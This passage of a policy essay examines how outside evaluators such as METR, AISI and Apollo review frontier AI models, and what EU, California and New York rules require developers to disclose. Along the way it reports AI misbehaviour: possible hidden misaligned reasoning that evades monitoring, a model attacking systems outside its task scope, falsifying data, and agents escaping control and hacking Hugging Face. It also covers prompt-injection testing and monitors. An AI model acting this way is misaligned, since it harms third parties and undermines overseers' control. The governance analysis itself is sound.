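| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
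| Total | 17 | 8 |

The ninth is probably METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers the request only partly addressed.

OpenAI's card gives combined figures for all the reviewers. They submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. Those nine are a different count from METR's nine. OpenAI and METR must have counted recommendations differently, because their totals are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made five, and even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six would give 11 urgent recommendations rather than 12. Perhaps OpenAI merged overlapping suggestions, or left out some of METR's that it considered out of scope.

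None of this suggests bad faith, but a total such as "11 of 22" is a poor summary of a review. OpenAI's 11 include both clarifying edits to the paper and new experiments. It can also be unclear whether a single recommendation was implemented. METR asked for plots showing how performance improves when the model uses more computation to answer, in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it added plots for both. METR found them for only one evaluation but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

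The most substantial changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. METR had noticed that an earlier model, o3, beat the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so this test might largely determine whether a model counted as High. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI trained the adversarial version of its model on more examples of faulty procedures and added a similar test built from unpublished procedures, so that no model could have seen the answers. Every model scored below the experts on both tests. The review thus produced better evidence, which supported OpenAI's eventual classification.

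OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and published its reasons. The first was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI said this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks used in its tests.

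These replies are short, but they give reasons that a specialist can dispute. They presumably answer SecureBio or Kang, since METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent items. The card gives no such reasons for the other eight recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt, although METR says OpenAI explained its rejections to METR.

The dispute over criteria was never resolved. OpenAI told METR that it decides whether a model is High through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry before testing, but did not share them. Using judgement has some merit, because a fixed threshold is only as reliable as the test, and an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated what models could do. But unless outsiders know what result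 would have counted as High, they cannot tell whether the tests could have changed the decision. As a compromise, METR suggested that OpenAI update its thresholds from time to time but share them with the public or its reviewers before running the relevant tests.

SecureBio also tested the model itself. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available for comparison at the time, but worse than OpenAI's own o3. The result was a concern because OpenAI was also considering whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological capabilities available in open models. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two more open models, came out while OpenAI was still working. OpenAI ran its own comparisons and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

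The later comparison was the right one to use, and OpenAI disclosed both comparisons. But an internal result that favoured the release replaced an external result that might have counted against it, and SecureBio's assessment did not cover the newer models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside review can also examine a developer's whole argument that its models are safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, and described it as practice for possible future obligations. The report covered models that Anthropic had already deployed, so METR's findings had no part in the original decision to release them.

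METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but disputed part of the reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this claim was imprecise about which tasks it covered and didn't apply to simple thoughts. A model might need to write out its steps to plan an elaborate deception, but not to notice that it is being tested. METR concluded that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would miss. It thought this possibility was unlikely, but it was slightly less confident in the report as a result.

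This disagreement is more informative than the agreement because it shows which step in Anthropic's argument is most likely to fail with a more capable model. METR also recommended better incident tracking, additional tests and filtering of training data.

The next reviews left a clearer record of what changed. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version (METR, 2026). METR reviewed the version of 11 February, then a revised one that it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, and said it expected the public report to change to match the revised version (METR, 2026). In May, it did much the same for a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk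 report (METR, 2026). Readers can compare the two reviews in each pair, which is roughly the kind of comparison OpenAI had METR remove from its gpt-oss account.

The changes recorded there were made to a document. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR finished, so neither pair of reviews shows that METR's advice altered the release.

### Outside review in Anthropic's policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July regularly allows for outside review but seldom requires it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board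 and trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its risks with those that other developers already impose.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and required that the Trust approve the reviewers.

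The timetable makes it hard for an outside review to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The executives may have made their decision a month before those comments are due. They do receive any outside feedback available when they decide, and Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and trust begin theirs.

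Reviewers must say where they disagree with Anthropic and whether the redactions matter to those disagreements. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. But the rules on external review don't require Anthropic to reply, and it says it wants reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own employees. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced risk reports, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

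Anthropic doesn't tie risk reports to launches, so a model can come out between two reports. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, after its August risk report. Under the policy's timetable, the next report was due between November and February, so a review of it would come at least several weeks after the release. Outsiders can therefore contribute to an individual launch only through testing that Anthropic arranges separately and describes in the system card.

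### What outsiders contributed in September 2026

Outside testing can appear to contribute little to release decisions in Anthropic's recent cards. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the models' ability to speed up AI research to be in line with current trends, and added that METR's testing produced findings "consistent with this assessment". Anthropic did raise its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, but because of recent unplanned incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The July card for Opus 5 similarly reports cyber range testing by AISI alongside five of Anthropic's own cyber evaluations.

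A finding described as "consistent with" a conclusion is weak support for it unless readers know what result would have been inconsistent. If METR's test could have detected only a very large acceleration, almost any model would have produced a consistent finding.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests resistance to attacks. Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to redirect an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is good evidence that Astra improved, but it doesn't show whether 8.5% is low enough for an agent that can move money or delete files, or whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch at 20%.

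According to Futurum Group, the card also reports AISI's less favourable finding about simulated attacks outside the task's scope. The card also includes Apollo Research's finding that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. MindStudio, a software vendor, says Apollo had roughly three days to test, though its account is secondhand.

It is harder to tell how OpenAI responded to these findings. Astra's new protections include a monitor for misaligned behaviour that runs whenever the public model uses tools. OpenAI says the monitor uses significant computing power. It should catch unrequested attacks like those AISI observed. But OpenAI attributes its safeguards for internal use to the Hugging Face incident and its own finding that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. It says its experience of using Astra internally then shaped the public safeguards. AISI's result may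 have contributed, or OpenAI may have decided on the monitor before receiving it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version of the full card, lists the seven most important things to know about the launch. One is that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but the overview leaves out an unfavourable finding, the out-of-scope attacks that AISI observed. It also refers to external jailbreak testing without naming a tester. The full card has a dated change log, in which OpenAI recorded on 9 September that it had expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI could use a similar log to record when each outside finding arrived and what it did in response.

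Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a much more drastic decision than any of the others. The reported reason does not show whether an outside evaluator had found the same fault first, or had seen the model at all.

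The case suggests that a developer may hold back a model even when nobody forces it to. It also shows that a prudent decision is not evidence that outside evaluation works. Cancelling a public release does not settle how the company's own staff may use the model, which is also a deployment decision.

### Whether outside findings should bind a release

Critics of the present arrangement argue that developers gain credibility by disclosing evaluations even when the findings could not affect a release. Many readers who see a respected evaluator's name in a system card will assume that the evaluator could have objected and that someone would have had to listen. If no result could have delayed the launch, the name reassures readers more than the testing justifies. GPT-5.5 illustrates this concern, because OpenAI could cite AISI's search for jailbreaks even though AISI never verified the repaired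 version. Evaluators themselves warn against reading too much into their work. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that participating companies had no right to approve the publication, which it calls a meaningful improvement, but that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

The argument against letting evaluators approve models is that they lack the mandate, evidence and accountability to do so. In its gpt-oss review, for example, METR examined a method in two areas of risk, but was not asked to weigh the benefits of open weights or decide whether they should be released. The evidence is often thin because an evaluator may have had only a few days with an earlier checkpoint. Finally, no public authority appointed METR or Apollo to decide what people may use, and if either wrongly blocked a useful model, most of the harm would fall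 on others.

Giving evaluators a veto over releases might also make evaluations worse. A developer that chooses its own evaluators would have a strong reason to pick lenient ones, or to narrow the question until a bad answer is unlikely. I find this the most persuasive objection to a veto, though it applies only when the developer selects the evaluators.

Competition gives developers another reason to resist. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its industry-wide recommendation is close to the critics' position, since third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. Anthropic expects this might be done through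 national regulation, with voluntary review by independent bodies sooner. Until then, Anthropic's executives make these decisions for its own models.

The competitive argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a short delay. Giving AISI another week to test the repaired GPT-5.5 safeguards would hardly have changed who leads the industry. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A limited binding rule could, for example, require whoever finds a serious jailbreak to retest the fix before launch. Such a rule would avoid most of the objections to a general veto, because the evaluator would be competent to judge the fix and would already know how to collect the evidence.

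### A duty to answer

A middle position leaves the decision with the developer but requires it to answer significant findings in public. For each one, the developer would state when it received the finding, who considered it, whether it accepted it, and what it changed or why it changed nothing. OpenAI's appendix on gpt-oss comes close to this for the three urgent recommendations it rejected. For AISI's result on Astra, an invented answer might read:

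> We received this finding two weeks before release, and our Safety Advisory Group considered it. We accept that the model sometimes attacks targets outside its task. We did not retrain it and instead rely on the monitor, which stopped 46 of 50 such attacks when we repeated the test. AISI has not checked that figure.

A reader could disagree with that decision, and a customer could decide not to give the agent access to its network. A statement that outside testing informed the release gives them little basis for doing either.

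The duty would work only if the evaluator could publish its own list of findings. Otherwise, the developer could answer the easy ones and omit the rest. Given the confusion over the gpt-oss counts, both sides should probably also use the same numbered list. To keep the work manageable, the developer might be required to answer only the findings that the evaluator marks as urgent, but evaluators would then be tempted to mark too many.

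If an answer would reveal secrets or an unrepaired weakness, the developer could give it to its board or a government institute, then tell the public that it had done so and when it would publish the rest. Empty answers are a harder problem, because a rule that requires a reply can't ensure that the reply is good. "We considered this as part of a holistic process" would satisfy such a rule. An evaluator with a right to respond could at least say that the question remains open, as METR did about OpenAI's thresholds. Transluce's planned follow-up at OpenAI, which is meant to cover release decisions, might let an outsider compare such answers with the company's internal records.

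Developers can reasonably object that publicly explaining how they responded to findings would give competitors and litigants a list of risks the company knew about and accepted. That prospect might lead developers to commission fewer evaluations or press evaluators for milder wording. This is a real concern while outside testing is voluntary, and it would be smaller where the law already required developers to justify a release. But a company that would be embarrassed to publish its reason for overriding a finding has some cause to reconsider that reason before launch.

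## What laws and codes require

No rule now in force requires developers to respond publicly to an evaluator's findings. Existing legal duties mostly concern whether an outside evaluation took place and what a regulator learns about it. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but nearly all the detail they require goes to a regulator. California requires a short public statement, and New York has largely followed California.

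### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that supply a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model and assess and mitigate the risks, but it specifies little of the method.

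The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can refuse to sign and show compliance another way. Meta refused in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

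Signatories to the code must have qualified independent external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to doing their own evaluations. There are two exceptions, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). One applies when a developer can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed. The other applies when the developer has made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. The code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

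The second exception is sensible in a field with a few dozen evaluators. But a developer could also qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would therefore need to ask why the candidates declined.

Under the code, evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and other resources. Its examples of access that may be adequate include access to activations, gradients, chains of thought, the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, and logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. Charnock and colleagues, who based their three access levels on the code, interpret it as requiring at least black-box access.

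The code treats at least 20 business days as a sign that evaluators had adequate time for most risks and methods. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't establish a breach, because the figure is only indicative and OpenAI used several evaluators, but a regulator could ask OpenAI to explain the gap.

The code protects evaluators better after a release than before it. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it for research on systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has been assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing customers' data. A developer's disclosure policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30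 business days. Evaluators who test an unreleased checkpoint have no equivalent right to publish and depend on the contracts they sign.

### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

Signatories describe each model's risks in a model report, which they send to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the EU market. They may take up to 15 more business days if they send an interim report first. They must send the model report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

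The report must cover most of what a reader would want to know about an outside evaluation:

- any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations permit;
- why the developer chose those evaluators, or which exception applied if it used none;
- the access and other resources the evaluators received;
- how the evaluations were run and scored, and what the testers did to elicit the model's abilities;
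- how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether and how the external evaluators' input informed that decision.

The final item comes closest in current rules to requiring developers to respond to evaluators' findings, but a developer could describe the evaluators' general influence without addressing each finding. Still, an official could return an answer such as "outside testing helped inform our decision" because it doesn't explain how.

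The provision on evaluators' reports also says that evaluators should keep control over the publication of their findings. But it applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so it doesn't override a contract that gives the developer a right of approval.

The invented laboratory tested an April checkpoint for three days through a chat window. Under the code, its client would have to tell the AI Office both facts, explain why it chose that laboratory, and describe what the result contributed to the June release. The AI Office would probably notice that three days is much less than 20. It could still miss the paragraph about a second pathogen, because the code requires available reports but has no rule about earlier drafts.

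Very little of this has to be made public. Signatories must publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security measures. Developers may remove material to protect those measures or sensitive commercial information. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This provision does not require the summary to name an outside evaluator or to mention that one took part.

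This arrangement makes some sense because a full model report describes weaknesses in safeguards, and a developer is likely to be more candid with a regulator than with its competitors. Officials can also compare reports from several companies, which no outside reader can do. But the public has to trust the AI Office to read the reports critically, and can't tell from a thin summary whether the full report was any better.

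### Scoring the evaluators

The code calls for qualified, independent evaluators, and the AI Office is working out how to judge both qualities. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. It wants a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

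The AI Office expects evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk and skill in running evaluations. An independent evaluator should also be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". That is broader than AEF-1's rule, which excludes organisational or financial *control*. A developer that pays an evaluator's fee doesn't control the evaluator, but it is hard to argue that the fee has no financial influence. On a strict reading, any assessor who accepts OpenAI's offer of payment would not fully meet this standard, and the free tokens given to METR might also count as financial influence.

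A score handles such cases better than a pass mark would. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a developer is less financially dependent on it than one that earns 80%, but a pass mark has to treat them alike or draw an arbitrary line between them. However, a single score can hide the reason for it. An evaluator with excellent biologists and a large financial tie could get the same total as an unpaid one with mediocre biologists, so readers need to see expertise and independence scored separately.

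Participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns and suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office presents the report as its current view, which may change. For now, the scoring system is guidance on how officials are thinking, and failing it has no legal consequence for an evaluator.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its main enforcement powers a year later. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

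The Commission can now demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The evaluators wouldn't need the provider's consent, unlike every private evaluator described so far. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

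A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is voluntary, so breaking it is not itself an offence, but the Commission can consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the fine. A signatory that skipped outside evaluation without meeting either exception would struggle to use the code to show that it complied with the Act, though it could try to show this in another way.

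These powers let the AI Office check what developers tell it privately. If a developer says that evaluators had ample access, the AI Office can ask for the correspondence. But confidentiality rules also bind the Commission, so a company could correct a misleading account of an evaluation without readers of its system card finding out.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information on their websites, whereas the AI Act has them send it to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Digital Policy Alert reports that SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026.

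The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report.

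Summaries of SB 53 differ on which developers must include the statement about evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both describe it as part of a report that all frontier developers must publish. ZwillGen, another law firm, says the requirement applies only to large developers. The statute supports ZwillGen's reading, because the requirement appears in a paragraph addressed to large frontier developers. A smaller company with a frontier model can therefore omit the statement.

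"Extent" is vague and could mean the number of evaluators, the range of risks they tested, or how much of the work they did. SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The invented sentence about a laboratory that "tested the model before release and found no serious risk" would probably also satisfy this requirement, because it reports that one laboratory was involved and the law doesn't require details such as dates, versions or tools.

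Another part of SB 53 might apply to that sentence. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A claim of "no serious risk", based on tests that covered an old checkpoint and one pathogen, could well mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer would point out that every word was true, and the state would have to show that the omissions made the claim materially misleading.

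The law also makes developers' promises partly enforceable. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must include how it uses third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of its protections. If a company commits in its framework to having an outside laboratory test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and then releases a model without that test, the state can seek a penalty. The company can avoid this by changing the framework before the release, but it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Developers may therefore prefer to promise less, for example by committing to outside tests only "where appropriate".

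SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule is useful but leaves a large gap, because it covers only the documents the developer must publish. It wouldn't require the developer to mention a paragraph it had cut from the laboratory's own report.

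Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only their staff use. The public doesn't see these summaries, and the law doesn't require them to describe outside evaluation.

The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Penalties for several violations could add up, and the publicity might harm a developer more than the penalty, but the EU's maximum penalty is much higher.

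### The audit that California dropped

An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give what the analysis calls a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

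The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a robust requirement for third-party verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the governor's own expert report on frontier AI, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and described how tobacco companies had distorted public understanding.

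The criticism seems right about the law's weakest point. If a developer writes that evaluators were extensively involved, the attorney general has no routine way to find out that they had only three days. A whistleblower, whom SB 53 protects, could reveal it, and an evaluator that publishes its own terms could contradict the developer. But neither can be relied on, whereas an annual auditor would check every year. In the legislature's defence, requiring audits before there are enough competent auditors would mostly produce certificates, which might reassure the public more than having no audits would.

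Two other California proposals concern the evaluators themselves. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. This defence would give developers a strong reason to seek outside review, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. In those versions, neither proposal focused on what developers tell the public when they release a model.

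### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it after its first passage to follow California's SB 53 closely. As in SB 53, the main duties apply to large developers, which must publish a safety framework and cover third-party evaluators in the summary they publish with a new model. A developer that already complies with SB 53 should have little to add about its evaluators.

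New York's penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. If that office tells developers what it expects, it might do more than the statute's wording to settle what counts as an adequate statement about outside evaluation.

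Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. Developers in California can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved, which an audit requirement doesn't allow.

An annual audit suits checks on whether a company follows its own procedures, which change slowly, but it is poorly suited to individual models because several can be released between audits. Opus 5.5, for example, came out between two of Anthropic's risk reports. Readers in 2028 will need to distinguish between statements that independent auditors reviewed the company and statements that someone independent tested the model they are using.

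### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to have internal controls and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it.

The accord also doesn't specify how the reviews must be done. A company could keep the promise by inviting several organisations to work inside it for a year and publish what they like, or by hiring one firm to look at a single control for a week and report privately to management. Both would count as independent external review, so a reader who learns only that a company honours the accord can't tell which took place. OpenAI has tied its embedded assessments to the accord, but the terms governing them are in its agreements with the four assessors.

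The accord may still be useful. It commits Meta, xAI and others to a principle that some developers had adopted only informally. Journalists can also ask each signatory to name its evaluator, and the risk of embarrassment puts the most pressure on companies that have promised something specific.

### The FRONTIER Act

A proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is among its five original cosponsors. Its sponsors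 took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

The bill would license competing verification organisations. They could develop their own methods but would all judge companies by the same public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. This description comes from Fathom (2026), Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, which developed and promotes this model of verification and so isn't a neutral source.

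An evaluator that writes a harsh report now risks losing its access to the developer. Licensing would give verifiers a reason not to be lenient, because they could lose their licence for writing a soft report. But if developers choose their own verifiers, competition could still favour lenient ones, depending on how soon the government notices bad work. A verifier's failure might become obvious only after an accident, and catastrophic accidents may be too rare to provide regular feedback.

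Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This suggests that the bill, as introduced, would give officials limited power to act early on an unfavourable audit.

In mid-September the bill was still before lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for third-party reviews, though OpenAI did not support everything in the bill. The sponsors want uniform national standards so that rules don't vary by state. If a final version displaced the state laws, its publication rules would determine whether the public learned more or less about outside evaluations. An audit that only the government sees would be a stronger check than a sentence in a California transparency report, but the public would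 learn nothing from it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings its two claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under SB 53, the state's disclosure law.

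The unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Under the "unlawful" branch, a claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support this one. But the complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it broke its internal policies. The danger itself is the subject of the nuisance claim. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also includes the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems in the unfair competition claim.

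The theory of deception is close to what SB 53 prohibits. SB 53 bars misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published framework. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the older law, the state can argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading without first showing that they concerned a risk on that scale.

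The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators. It says that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

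OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" that included publishing detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI is thus using an outside investigation in its public defence, so the scope of that investigation matters. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well its safeguards worked, which is a central issue in the suit.

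The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from any misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents against both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted differently, for instance by treating every misleading statement as a violation. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

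Documents may be the most valuable outcome for readers of evaluations. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. It might include OpenAI's exchanges with its outside investigators about redactions. Myrow adds that getting this account depends on the parties not settling before trial.

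California's suit over a company's assurances about testing didn't need a rule about evaluators, because general laws against deception already apply to what companies choose to say. A vague or inflated claim of outside testing in a system card could therefore carry some legal risk even where no statute requires the claim. Those laws are much less useful when a company says nothing. A developer worried about liability may decide it is safest to disclose as little as possible, unless another law sets a minimum.

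### The duties compared

The table covers the rules and promises that apply by January 2027. It leaves out Illinois' audits, which start in 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. "Nothing" in the table means nothing specific to outside evaluation.

| Item | EU code, to the AI Office | EU code, to the public | California and New York, to the public | White House Accord | Required by none of them |
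|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Why the developer chose the evaluator, or why it used none | Nothing | The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved | A promise to use an independent auditor or evaluator | The exact question, and who paid |
| Scope | How evaluations were run, and how scores compare across versions | High-level results of the whole risk assessment | Summary of the developer's risk assessments and their results | Nothing | A public list of the versions and deployment paths that outsiders tested |
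| Access | Access and resources the evaluators received | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A list of the requests the developer refused |
| Redactions | Full model report, except where national security law prevents it | Nothing; the developer may remove sensitive material | Character and reason for redactions in the developer's own documents | Nothing | An account of what the developer cut from the evaluator's report |
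| Limitations | Assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | An account of what the outside evaluation could not establish |
| Effect on release | Whether and how evaluators' input informed the decision | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A public answer to each significant finding |

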